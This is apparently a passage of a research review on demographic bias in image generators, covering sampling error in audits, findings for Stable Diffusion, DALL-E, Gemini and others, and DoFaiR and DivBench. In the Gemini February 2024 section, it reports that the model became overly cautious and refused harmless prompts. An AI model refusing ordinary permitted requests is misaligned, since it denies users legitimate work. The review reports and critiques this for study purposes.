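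The definition of MPR allows $x$ to be an embedding, which would avoid labels. The paper's experiments use demographic attributes instead, to reduce noise, so they depend on labelled images as any other count does. Embeddings would also make the result harder to interpret. If the reference set is a collection of real photographs such as FairFace, the largest difference between it and a generator's images could be that only the reference images are photographs. Someone would have to look at images from both sets and decide what distinguishes them, which would mean labelling the people if the difference is race or gender.

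## Audits that count people in generated images

Most evidence about the diversity of image generators comes from audits that count the people in generated images by demographic group. Even if the auditors labeled every person correctly, the result would depend on how many images they generated, which prompts they chose and what they compared each group's share with.

### How many images are enough

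Suppose that women make up a share $p$ of a generator's images for one prompt. In $n$ independent images, the observed share will usually (95% of the time) fall within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the true one. The table gives this margin for a generator that draws men and women equally often. The third column gives the largest share a group can have and still be absent from one sample in 20. The last two columns give the balanced generator's average results, although its true distance from equal shares is 0 and its true entropy is 0.693 nats.

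| Images | Margin at 50% (points) | Largest share that may go unseen | Average distance from equal shares | Average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±49 | 53% | 0.188 | 0.541 |
| 10 | ±31 | 26% | 0.123 | 0.640 |
| 30 | ±18 | 9.5% | 0.072 | 0.676 |
| 100 | ±10 | 3.0% | 0.040 | 0.688 |
| 10,000 | ±1 | 0.03% | 0.004 | 0.693 |

A model that depicts women and men equally often could produce only two women in ten images. If an auditor sees no Black people among 30 generated doctors, the model could still depict close to 10% of doctors as Black.

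The errors in the last two columns all go in the same direction. An observed share is too high about as often as too low, so it is right on average. But total variation distance increases with a surplus of either men or women, so chance imbalances don't cancel out. Entropy is highest at equal shares, so any chance imbalance lowers it. Small samples therefore make a diverse generator look less diverse, and averaging the scores of many prompts doesn't remove the error.

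*A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) generates ten images per occupation and reports the percentage that show the more common gender. A generator equally likely to show either gender would average about 62% on this measure, not 50%, because ten images often split unevenly by chance.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that their 47,040-prompt benchmark, *BiasIG*, gives almost the same overall score with one image per prompt as with eight. Their score for a neutral prompt is $(\cos + 1)/2$, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the generated and reference shares. If the reference is half men and half women, one image scores 0.854 whether it shows a man or a woman, so a balanced generator would tie with one that draws only men. With eight images, the balanced generator would average 0.97 and the other would stay at 0.854.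 A score can therefore be stable across image counts because it doesn't distinguish balanced generators from one-sided ones.

The number of images an audit needs depends on its purpose. *IMPLICIT-Bench* recommends at least three seeds per prompt, because scores from two single seeds correlate at only 0.62, while the mean of three has a reliability of 0.83. Three seeds may be enough to rank prompts by how stereotyped their images are, but they can't establish the share of women for any one prompt, since three portraits can only give 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, generated 10,000 images per profession with SDXL, which reduces the margin of error to about one percentage point.

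### One wording is one piece of evidence

That one-point margin applies only to the exact prompt. Ten thousand images for "a photo of a doctor" say very little about "a doctor at work", because every one of them shares whatever is peculiar to the first wording. If the share of women varies between wordings with standard deviation $\tau$, an audit with $m$ wordings and $n$ images for each estimates the average share with a standard error of roughly

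$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{p(1-p)}{mn}}$$

More images per wording shrink only the second term. Suppose $\tau$ is 10 percentage points and the average share is 50%. One wording with 10,000 images gives a margin of error of 20 points, while 20 wordings with five images each give 11. The 100 images therefore give a better estimate for doctors in general than the 10,000 do, although five images are too few to estimate the share for any single wording.

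Most audits use prompts about occupations, partly because governments publish statistics on them, but the results may not carry over to other prompts. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, therefore wrote 3,217 prompts about everyday activities, objects and settings, and generated 200 images per prompt with five models. Luo and colleagues include prompts about personal characteristics. For "an attractive person", the five models whose results they print produced 65% to 90% women, 79% to 100% white people, and almost nobody over 30.

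Auditors also discard some images. Girrbach and colleagues removed pictures without people and pictures that mixed men and women, which left about 2.3 million of 3.2 million. The shares they report describe only the remaining images, so a generator gets no credit for often drawing mixed groups. Some generators also refuse prompts. If a generator refuses 20% or more of the prompts about race or religion, *IMPLICIT-Bench* advises comparing it only on the ones it answers and reporting the refusal rate next to the score.

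### The audits of 2023

The first widely cited audits divided their images among prompts very differently. *DALL-EVAL*, by Cho, Zala and Bansal, covered 83 professions but made only nine images per prompt. It measured gender skew by how far the share of men was from one half, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.362, Karlo 0.355 and minDALL-E 0.198. The paper evidently scored each profession separately, since Karlo's pooled output was about 61% men and would have scored only 0.11. With nine images, a generator equally likely to show men and women would average 0.137, so chance may explain much of minDALL-E's score, though not the other two.

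Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used ten prompts with 100 images each, according to Mucher and colleagues' list of sample sizes in earlier audits. One prompt, "a person stealing", produced people with dark skin although it mentioned no race, according to *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*.

Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, used 50 images per prompt to compare 43 occupations with American labour statistics. Women's share of the images was within five percentage points of their share of the workforce in only eight occupations for DALL-E 2 and seven for Stable Diffusion. Because of sampling error in 50 images, even a generator that matched the workforce perfectly would pass this test only about half the time for an evenly mixed occupation, and about three quarters of the time for one with 10% women. Seven or eight out of 43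 is still far too few for chance to explain.

Across occupations, the share of women in the generated images correlated with the real share at 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. Both models ranked the occupations roughly correctly but often exaggerated the differences. DALL-E 2 generated almost no female chief executives or programmers, and nearly all of Stable Diffusion's nurses and housekeepers were women. DALL-E 2 generated no Black people for 72% of the occupations. For any one occupation, 50 images without a Black person are compatible with a true share of up to 6% in the model's output, but the same result across many occupations is much stronger evidence that the share is low.

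### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown audited 8,000 images to find out whether newer models do better. The audit covers 20 occupations, half historically associated with men and half with women. The last two columns of the table give the average difference between the share of women in the generated images and their share of the American workforce.

| Model | Men | Average distance from 50% (points) | Women, all 20 jobs (points) | Women, ten "female" jobs (points) |
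|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | −27.1 | −41.1 |
| SD 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | −27.6 | −39.8 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 | −31.2 | −45.9 |
| SD 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | −20.4 | −26.0 |

Gupta and Brown write in their abstract that the models underrepresent women by 20 to 46 points on average, but that range combines two columns. The shortfall is 20 to 31 points across all 20 occupations and reaches 46 only for the ten historically female jobs.

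Men appeared in 57.6% of the images for those ten jobs, so the models did more than exaggerate stereotypes. Women are 82% of American social workers but 22% of those in SD 2.1's images. For teachers, the figures are 74% and 17%. A model that only amplified the workforce's imbalance would have overrepresented women among social workers. These models seem to combine occupational stereotypes with a general tendency to generate men.

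SDXL, one of the most widely used models, was the most skewed of the four. SD 3 Medium's average shortfall against the workforce is almost seven points smaller than SD 1.5's, but the two models have the same average distance from an even split. The smaller shortfall comes entirely from the historically female jobs. In the ten historically male jobs, the averages imply a shortfall of about 15 points for SD 3 Medium and 13 for SD 1.5.

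The large differences can't be due to sampling error, since each occupation has 100 images per model. The averages are less certain to hold for work in general, because Gupta and Brown picked the occupations to cover a range of fields rather than at random. They also ran every model at the same resolution and guidance strength, so the comparison holds for those settings.

Later open models still show this pattern. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested image generators on 12 occupations, and the best performer, HiDream-I1-Dev, drew mostly male doctors and athletes, mostly female nurses and fashion models, and too many people with light skin.

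### English and German prompts

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five models on 151 occupations in English and German. It used 1,057 prompts and generated four images per prompt with each model, for a total of 21,140. Four images tell us very little about a single prompt, so only the pooled results are informative.

Midjourney v6.1, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated more than 55% men in both languages. DALL-E 3 generated men and women about equally, and FLUX.1-dev generated more women than men. DALL-E 3 also had the lowest average distance from equal shares, 0.195. If Klassert and colleagues scored each prompt separately, a balanced generator would average almost exactly the same score with four images per prompt. They compare 0.195 with a score of 0.198 for "DALL-E 2" in *DALL-EVAL*, but that score is for minDALL-E and comes from nine images, with which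 a balanced generator would average a lower score.

Language had a clear effect on race. The table shows the percentage of faces that the classifier labelled White.

| Model | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 43.0% | 46.3% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 69.7% | 81.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 86.8% | 93.8% |
| Playground v2.5 | 91.5% | 88.2% |

The effect on gender is harder to interpret. Across all five models, women made up 14.0% of construction and maintenance workers with English prompts and 29.5% with German prompts, which Klassert and colleagues read as less bias in German. But German job titles have grammatical gender. *Buchhalter*, the masculine word for an accountant, can also refer to accountants in general, while *Buchhalterin* always means a woman. The German prompts include explicitly feminine titles. According to Rinner (2025), a report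 from the Technical University of Munich, such titles produced almost only women in a study of the prompt collection that *BAFIS* extends.

Klassert and colleagues left the feminine titles out of their distance scores, but they don't mention leaving them out of the shares by sector. If a quarter of the German faces came from feminine titles and all of those were women, only about 6% of the other construction workers would be women, a smaller share than in English. With the feminine titles left out, the distance scores show no significant difference in gender between the languages.

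Most surprisingly, Klassert and colleagues found that image generators were not generally more skewed than German employment statistics. In technical and engineering jobs, every model except Playground v2.5 drew a smaller share of men than expected from those statistics. Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Generative AI*, had found generators more skewed than the American workforce, as did Naik and Nushi, and Gupta and Brown.

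This doesn't mean that generators exaggerate American inequality but not German inequality. The German comparison uses broad sectors, and a sector average can hide exaggeration within it, just as all-female nurses and all-male engineers average out to an even split. Klassert and colleagues also had to fit their 151 occupations to the official sectors as best they could. They used the same number of prompts for each occupation, whereas employment figures give common jobs more weight.

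Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because women's average workforce share in Gupta and Brown's 20 occupations is almost exactly 50%, and a large gap remains after pooling them. The choice of models also matters, since *BAFIS* includes two that did not favour men, and the feminine job titles may matter as well. A fair test would use one model and one set of neutral prompts, and compare the results for each occupation with both countries' statistics.

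*The Digital Mirror* (2025), a smaller audit using Finnish statistics, adds another conflicting result, this time for DALL-E 3. The model was the most balanced in *BAFIS*, but here it drew 3.2% women for occupations that are gender-balanced in Finland. That is two women in about 60 images, too few to plausibly be chance if the model drew women and men equally often. Another generator, Ideogram, drew 48.4% women for the same occupations, and its results were within the real range in all five groups of occupations. DALL-E 3 automatically rewrites prompts before drawing, so the two audits could differ because of the wording, the rewriting or the version of the service, and neither result can be generalized to DALL-E 3 as a whole.

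### Places, jobs and surnames

Mucher and colleagues studied race using three kinds of prompt that can be compared with American census data: "A person who works as a …", "A person from …" and "A person with the last name …". They used 50 prompts of each kind and made 100 images per prompt with each of three models, 45,000 in all. Every prompt also asked for a neutral expression and a plain background in the style of an ID photo, which makes the faces easier to label but less like those generated in ordinary use. The table gives the average total variation distance from the census.

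| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |

Some of this distance is sampling noise. If a town were 60% White, 19% Hispanic, 12% Black, 6% Asian and 3% other, a generator that matched those proportions perfectly would still show an average distance of about 0.06 in samples of 100 images. The observed distances are far larger.

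Mucher and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.309 to 0.320 for Flux Schnell's average of 0.310. This interval is too narrow to include the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Distances for individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.174, so another 150 prompts of the same kind could easily move the average by 0.03. The average also sits near the bottom of its interval, as do most of the other averages. This would happen if the interval came from resampling the images, because resampling adds noise, which raises the distance. These problems don't affect the main comparison, in which Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast are tied and Stable Diffusion is clearly further from the census.

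The tied models err in different ways, which the distance doesn't show because it measures only the size of the error, not which groups are over- or underrepresented. All three drew too few Black people, but Imagen 4 Fast was the most extreme, with 172 in 15,000 images, or about 1%. The prompts included surnames and places for which more than 40% of people are Black. Surnames strongly linked to one origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, gave distances below 0.1 for every model. Mucher and colleagues chose prompts associated with particular racial groups, so their averages don't describe a typical request.

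Stable Diffusion's images were furthest from the census but had the most varied skin tones. These results are compatible because being diverse is different from matching the census. The images had a smaller share of white people and a larger share of Asian people than the census, which moved them further from it without making them more uniform.

It also drew Black people with darker skin, with an average lightness of 31.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast. Mucher and colleagues calculated this by averaging the colours of the skin pixels. They acknowledge that lighting and shadows can affect the result, so darker pictures may account for part of the difference.

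Images with varied skin tones could still show similar faces. Mucher and colleagues also compared images using two embeddings, one for the whole picture and one for the face. Of the three models, Stable Diffusion produced the most similar images by both measures. For each racial group, they then took the average similarity among its images and subtracted the average similarity between its images and those of other groups. In all three models, images classified as Black resembled one another more than images in other groups did. A model could therefore generate the right number of Black people but give them very similar faces.

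This finding needs a comparison with real photographs, which Mucher and colleagues don't report. A face-recognition network that is worse at telling Black people apart would produce the same pattern even if the generated faces were realistically varied. Imagen's darkest faces had an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for the next group, but there were only 40 of them. If most came from prompts with the same few surnames and places, that could also make them more alike.

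### Which shares should the output match?

The same result can be good or bad depending on the reference. The table compares the images SD 3 Medium generated in Gupta and Brown's audit with equal shares and with the American workforce.

| Occupation | Women generated | Compared with 50% (points) | Compared with workforce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 58% | +8 | −29 |
| Teacher | 55% | +5 | −19 |
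| Pilot | 2% | −48 | −7 |
| Firefighter | 0% | −50 | −8 |

The two columns compare the same images with different standards. The images of nurses and teachers match equal shares to within sampling error, while those of pilots and firefighters are almost as far from equal shares as possible. However, the images of pilots and firefighters match the actual workforce more closely than those of nurses and teachers do.

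The best argument for equal shares is that a generator's pictures affect people's ideas of who belongs in a job, so copying an unequal workforce helps preserve it. Zhou and colleagues say that these tools should help shape a fairer future instead of reflecting today's biases. Mucher and colleagues, who don't endorse any one reference, imagine a Black schoolgirl who asks for a lawyer six times and gets a white man each time. They note that 5% of American lawyers are Black. If a generator matched this figure, a set of six images would include no Black lawyer 74% of the time. Equal shares also work for prompts with no official statistics, such as "a smiling person". The main weakness of equal shares is that they depend on how the auditor divides people into groups, especially for race.

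Some audits compare generated images with workforce statistics because a picture of an occupation suggests something about the people who do it, which can be more or less accurate. The comparison also separates what a generator adds from the inequality that already exists. Naik and Nushi use it, but say a match would show only that the model doesn't make the bias worse, not that its output is fair. The workforce figures can also be less definite than they look. Gupta and Brown use 48% as the share of women among scientists, but women are about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists, and nobody knows which kind of scientist the generator has drawn.

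Users seem to prefer realism. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, asked 719 Americans to estimate the proportion of men or women in six categories, including chief executives, nurses and thieves. Each participant then saw 11 pictures of ten people from one category, ranging from no women to ten, and judged which mix was appropriate. In every category, the average choice differed from an even split in the direction of the proportion participants believed was real. In three categories, the average preferred and estimated proportions did not differ significantly. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), users also often found stereotypical images closer to their expectations.

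Richter and colleagues point out that a preference doesn't determine what is ethically right. Participants also matched the pictures to their beliefs about reality, not to official statistics. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* cites research showing that images can change beliefs about how common a group is. If so, generators that follow people's beliefs could confirm errors that earlier images helped to create.

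For prompts that mention no occupation, auditors often choose between a national population and the world's as the reference. A national or local reference makes sense when the prompt names a place, or when a public body is choosing a system for its own residents. Mucher and colleagues suggest that one school district might want pictures that reflect its local population, while another might want more equal representation. The argument for the world population is that a prompt like "a person" names no country and people use the same generator everywhere. Luo and colleagues use the world population for general prompts and American workforce data for occupations, but call both practical proxies rather than universal targets.

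Mucher and colleagues' ranking could reverse if the models were compared with the world population instead of the US population. They observe that Stable Diffusion's large share of Asian people is closer to the world's than to the United States', but they did not calculate distances from the world population, so it is unknown whether Stable Diffusion would rank higher. The choice of population also matters for the German prompts, where 96.7% of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's faces are White. That share is far from the world's but closer to Germany's.

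Nizam and Davis propose letting users choose the target. This makes the choice visible, so others can dispute it, and lets an advertiser in Nairobi and a historian in Oslo choose different targets. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that it doesn't prevent someone from choosing a biased target. The developer also still has to choose a default, because many people will never set a target.

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* finds that researchers seldom defend their choice of target, whether equal shares or real-world statistics. It recommends that they justify this choice and, if they want to claim that a generator is fair, state in advance how large a deviation they will accept. Sampling error limits how strict such a rule can be. To show with 95% confidence that a generator's share of women is within five points of one half, an auditor would need at least 385 images for that prompt,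 even if exactly half of them showed women. None of the three audits from 2026 generated that many images for any single prompt.

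## Commercial systems: developers' figures, outside audits and the Gemini case

Auditors who run Stable Diffusion on their own computers can send a prompt straight to the model. People who ask ChatGPT or Gemini for a picture use a product with several stages, each of which can change who appears in the picture.

### From the user's prompt to the finished picture

In OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company announced that it was adding the image model to ChatGPT as a component. The user writes to a chat model, which can pass the request on, reword it or refuse it. Filters check the prompt before the image model draws anything, and then check the picture. If $u$ is the user's prompt and $x$ an image, the product's output distribution is

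$$P(x \mid u) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{r} R(r \mid u)\, M(x \mid r)\, A(x)$$

Here $R(r \mid u)$ is the probability that the product rewords $u$ as the prompt $r$, $M(x \mid r)$ is the probability that the model generates $x$ from $r$, and $A(x)$ is the probability that the filters let the picture through. Dividing by $Z$, the fraction of requests that end in a picture, makes the probabilities sum to 1. An outside auditor can observe only the left side of the equation.

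Rewording users' prompts can hide a skew in the model. Suppose the model draws women in 5% of its images for "a doctor" and in all of its images for "a female doctor". If the product inserts "female" into half of the requests for "a doctor", 52.5% of the resulting images will show women, although the model hasn't changed.

Filters can create a skew. If the model draws equal numbers of male and female swimmers, and a filter for sexual content blocks 20% of the women and 5% of the men, users will see 46% women. Balestri cites earlier tests of ChatGPT and Gemini that found the systems moderated female-specific content more strictly than male-specific content. The effect is probably small for everyday prompts, though it could matter for particular ones. In OpenAI's tests of 4o image generation on realistic prompts, the complete system refused 0.7% of the requests that its rules allowed. Removing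 a fraction $f$ of the images can't change any group's share by more than $f$, so filtering on that scale would shift the pooled shares by less than one percentage point.

The same model can also be part of several products. According to Google's announcement *Nano Banana 2*, developers can build the image model of that name into their own software through an API, Google's creative tool Flow uses it by default, and Google Ads uses it to suggest images. Each product can have its own prompt rewording and filters, and therefore its own output distribution.

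Two modes of the same product can produce different results. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. Before filtering, 22.0% of the images from the standard mode broke the rules, compared with 6.7% from "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request first. OpenAI attributes the difference to training the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. The test shows how much a step before image generation can change the output, although it didn't cover demographics.

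### OpenAI's figures for 2025

In its March 2025 addendum, OpenAI compared the demographics of people in images from 4o image generation and DALL-E 3. The prompts were neutral and described individuals, such as "a happy person", or groups, such as three construction workers. An automatic system labelled the people in the images, and OpenAI reported three kinds of figure.

The first measure is each group's share of all the people in the images. The second is entropy, rescaled so that 0 means only one group appears and 1 means all groups have equal shares. The third is the "frequency of heterogeneous outputs", the percentage of prompts for which 20 images included more than one gender, race or skin tone.

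| Measure | DALL-E 3, individuals | 4o, individuals | DALL-E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Prompts with both genders | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| White people | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Prompts with several races | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
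| Skin-tone entropy | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Prompts with several skin tones | 61% | 96% | 89% | 100% |

4o did better on every entropy and heterogeneity figure. The improvement in gender diversity for individuals was modest, and OpenAI acknowledges that the output still favours men.

The entropies OpenAI reports are evidently averages over prompts. Its figure for gender is 0.27, but a pooled split of 79% men and 21% women would have an entropy of 0.74 on the same scale. If each prompt contributed the same number of images, the difference of 0.47 comes from variation between prompts. Most of the gender variety in 4o's pictures of individuals therefore arose because some prompts produced mostly men and others mostly women.

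For 54% of the prompts, all 20 images showed the same gender, which gives an entropy of zero. The other 46% must have averaged about 0.59 to bring the overall average to 0.27. An entropy of 0.59 is roughly that of 17 people of one gender and three of the other, so even the prompts that OpenAI counts as heterogeneous were usually far from balanced.

A single exception in 20 images is enough for a prompt to count as heterogeneous. If women made up 5% of the people generated for a prompt, a set of 20 images would include at least one woman 64% of the time, and a set of 100 almost always would. The measure can therefore show whether a group is nearly absent, but it gives little information about how common the group is. It is even less informative for prompts that ask for several people, because 20 images of three construction workers contain 60 people.

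Entropy can also rise while some demographic groups become rarer. In pictures of individuals, the share of Black people rose from 0% with DALL-E 3 to 19% with 4o, but the share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%. In pictures of groups, the East Asian share fell from 13% to 4%. The shares of Southeast Asian people and of people in the darkest of the four skin-tone categories were 0% with both models.

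OpenAI declines to name a correct balance, so its results measure diversity but not representation. The bias section gives neither the number of prompts nor an error rate for the labels, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error. OpenAI also says it adjusted the shares to add up to 100%, but the gender shares for DALL-E 3's groups add up to 96%.

A separate test checked for "ahistorical and unrealistic" pictures. It used prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which OpenAI expected the same demographic result every time. The people pictured matched expectations in 92% of cases for DALL-E 3 and 97% for 4o. OpenAI considers the test to have little room left to show improvement, and labelling errors could account for much of the remaining 3%. The software developer Simon Willison said this part of the addendum seemed inspired by Gemini's early mistakes.

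### No demographic figures in the newer cards

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would use entropy and heterogeneous outputs as key measures of progress. Its April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, give no figures on gender, race or skin tone. The tables in both cards cover forbidden content, such as sexual or violent images. OpenAI may still measure diversity internally, but these cards don't show whether the newer models improved on 4o.

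Google's recent model cards have the same gap. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) mainly report how often people preferred one model's pictures to another's. The two 2026 cards mention diversity only as variety of style in "non-natural" images. On its product page for Gemini 3 Pro Image, Google DeepMind says it runs evaluations on representation, but gives no results there. Google had published shares by perceived gender, age and skin tone for an earlier model, Imagen 3.

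All three cards also advertise "historically accurate scenes". The cards for Gemini 3 Pro Image and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image include scores for factual accuracy, but none of the three has a score for whether the people in historical scenes have the right demographics.

### Two current systems and four neutral prompts

Without figures from the developers, the best evidence on recent commercial systems comes from outside audits. Balestri's audit, from early 2026, compared 1,600 images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with 1,600 from GPT Image 1.5, a successor to the image generator that OpenAI tested in 2025. It measured skin tone and used DeepFace to label gender, race and age. The last two columns of the table give the share of faces in the two lightest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types.

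| Prompt | Women, GPT | Women, Gemini | Lightest types, GPT | Lightest types, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 0.8% | 86.5% | 89% | 69% |
| a person | 36.2% | 99.0% | 94% | 28% |
| an individual | 8.0% | 89.8% | 90% | 51% |
| someone | 72.5% | 99.5% | 93% | 69% |

Both systems default to drawing white people, but their gender defaults are opposite. DeepFace labelled 96.9% of the people in GPT's images and 95.9% of those in Gemini's as white. Gemini drew no one labelled Black in 1,600 images, and GPT drew 38. Both mostly drew young adults, with an average apparent age of 31.7 for GPT and 26.5 for Gemini.

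The gender skews are too large for sampling error or ordinary mislabelling to explain. If Gemini's images are independent, a user who asks for four pictures of "someone" will get four women 98% of the time.

The results for skin tone are less consistent. Both systems default to light skin, but Gemini's output is more varied than you would expect from its racial labels. For the prompt "a person", 71% of its faces were Fitzpatrick type III or IV, though makeup and lighting may account for some of that.

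The race labels and skin-colour measurements conflict more clearly in GPT's results. Only four of its 1,600 faces had skin of the fourth type, and none were darker, so at least 34 of the 38 faces that DeepFace labelled Black had skin of the third type or lighter. Black people can have light skin, but so many such cases suggest that either DeepFace mislabelled some faces or the colour measurement made dark skin appear too light. The exact figures for dark-skinned people are therefore doubtful, but there is still clearly a shortage of them.

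Balestri suggests that Gemini may generate so many women because Google deliberately corrected for male bias and went too far. The audit can't test this because it treats the systems as black boxes. If Google did make such a correction, it had no comparable effect on race.

We also can't compare these results directly with OpenAI's. White people made up 67% of the individuals in OpenAI's 2025 test and 96.9% of those from GPT Image 1.5 in Balestri's. The newer model may be less diverse, but the tests also differed. OpenAI used other prompts, including occupations, and Balestri reached the models through APIs, which may skip the prompt rewording that happens in ChatGPT or the Gemini app. OpenAI could easily settle the question by testing both versions with the same prompts and labels.

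### Gemini in February 2024

An earlier attempt by Google to increase diversity had gone badly wrong. Google added image generation to the Gemini app in early February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that within three weeks users were sharing pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, and complaining that Gemini refused to draw white people. MobileSyrup (2024) described similar results for the American Founding Fathers. Google suspended the generation of images of people on Thursday 22 February, according to Fox Business's *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. It published an explanation the next day.

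In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explains what happened. The feature used Imagen 2, which Google had tuned to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. Raghavan names two mistakes. The tuning did not account for prompts that should not produce a range. Over time, the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

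Raghavan doesn't specify whether the tuning changed the model, the prompts or both. The first of the two mistakes puts the wrong people into pictures, while the second removes pictures altogether. If a product refuses requests for "a white veterinarian" but accepts requests for a Black teacher, white people become rarer in its total output even if every picture it produces is correct.

An overall diversity score would not have revealed the first mistake. Suppose, for example, a product receives 95 requests for a doctor for every five for a Viking, and there are four racial groups. Its model draws 90% of doctors as white and divides the rest equally among the other three groups. It draws every Viking as white, which we assume is historically correct.

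| Rule | Entropy of all images (nats) | Wrong Vikings |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity rule | 0.418 | 0% |
| Equal shares for every request | 1.386 | 75% |
| Equal shares for doctors only | 1.383 | 0% |

The rule that applies to every request achieves the highest possible entropy but gets three quarters of the Vikings wrong. Exempting the Vikings corrects all of them and lowers the entropy by less than 0.004, so an engineer who looked only at the pooled score would slightly prefer the worse rule.

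A viewer can tell that a picture of a Black Founding Father is wrong without seeing any others, because the prompt refers to real people who were all white. A single picture of a white doctor is not wrong in this way, so a viewer has to see many pictures to detect that a model shows too few doctors of other races. Developers who want to avoid both faults therefore have to check single pictures as well as the whole output.

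### Measuring too little and too much diversity

After the Gemini case, researchers began to measure this conflict. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DoFaiR, a collection of 756 groups of participants in historical events, 600 for testing race and 156 for testing gender. GPT-4o proposed the events and used Wikipedia passages to determine who took part. Two volunteers checked 130 of the entries and judged about 93% of the answers correct.

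Wan and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of each group, with and without an instruction to be diverse. The instruction either asked for people "from diverse racial groups" or stated that anyone could belong to the group regardless of skin colour. The researchers could not include Gemini because Google had stopped it from generating pictures of people.

FairFace labelled every face using seven racial categories. Without the instruction, DALL-E 3's pictures contained on average 1.3 more racial groups than the historical record. With it, they contained 2.0 or 2.2 more, depending on its wording. The percentage of categories that the pictures correctly included or left out fell from 64.9% to about 56.5%. Stable Diffusion changed in the same direction but by less.

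The starting error of 1.3 groups probably includes many labelling mistakes. If a picture shows six white people and the classifier mislabels 5% of faces, about a quarter of such pictures will appear to contain a second race. The increase after adding the instruction is therefore better evidence than the starting level.

Wan and colleagues report that the instructions increased the departure from real diversity levels by 181.66% on average. This is the average of four increases for DALL-E 3, which were 50% and 63% for race and 305% and 309% for gender. The gender increases are larger because the starting error for gender was small. One of the gender results also matches Stable Diffusion's to two decimal places on all four measures, which looks like a copying error. The racial figures are a safer guide to the size of the effect.

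DoFaiR also compares each picture with the whole group of participants. If white, Black and East Asian people took part in an event, a picture of two people loses points because it can't include all three groups. A generator could therefore draw participants in the right proportions over many pictures and still score badly. This doesn't affect events whose participants all belonged to one group, which are the clearest cases of the Gemini problem.

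Adding facts to the prompt largely removed the conflict. In one version, a language model read relevant Wikipedia passages and wrote guidance about the participants. DALL-E 3 received this guidance along with the diversity instruction. Its pictures contained about one extra racial group, fewer than when it had no instruction, and showed up to 69.5% of the categories correctly.

DivBench, which Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, introduced, tests for both faults. Its 60 prompts include 20 that leave gender and race open, such as "farmer", 20 that fix gender, such as "pope", and 20 that fix race, such as "Maasai person". Friedrich and colleagues made 100 images per prompt with each of nine generators and had LLaVA, a vision-language model, label them. They calculate two scores from the set of groups that appear:

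$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct groups that appear}}{\text{all groups that appear}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct groups that appear}}{\text{all correct groups}}$$

Low precision indicates too much diversity, and low recall indicates too little. If a generator draws both men and women as popes, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, because men are the only correct group. If it draws only men as chief executives, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, because women are missing.

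Almost all the generators had high precision, but many had low recall. DALL-E 3, Imagen 3, Flux and every version of Stable Diffusion drew too narrow a range of people. Adobe's Firefly was the exception. It had the highest recall but was more likely than the others to change attributes that the prompt had fixed. It also had the highest F1, a score that weights precision and recall equally. A developer who wants to avoid another Gemini case should therefore report precision and recall separately, since a generator can have the highest F1 and still change attributes the prompt fixed, for example by drawing a pope as a woman.

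These scores depend on how many pictures a group must appear in to count as present. If one is enough, a generator that draws one woman among 100 chief executives gets full recall, and one mislabelled picture of a pope halves precision. Some fixed attributes are also debatable. The prompts with a fixed race include "olympic medal winner", although people of every race have won Olympic medals.

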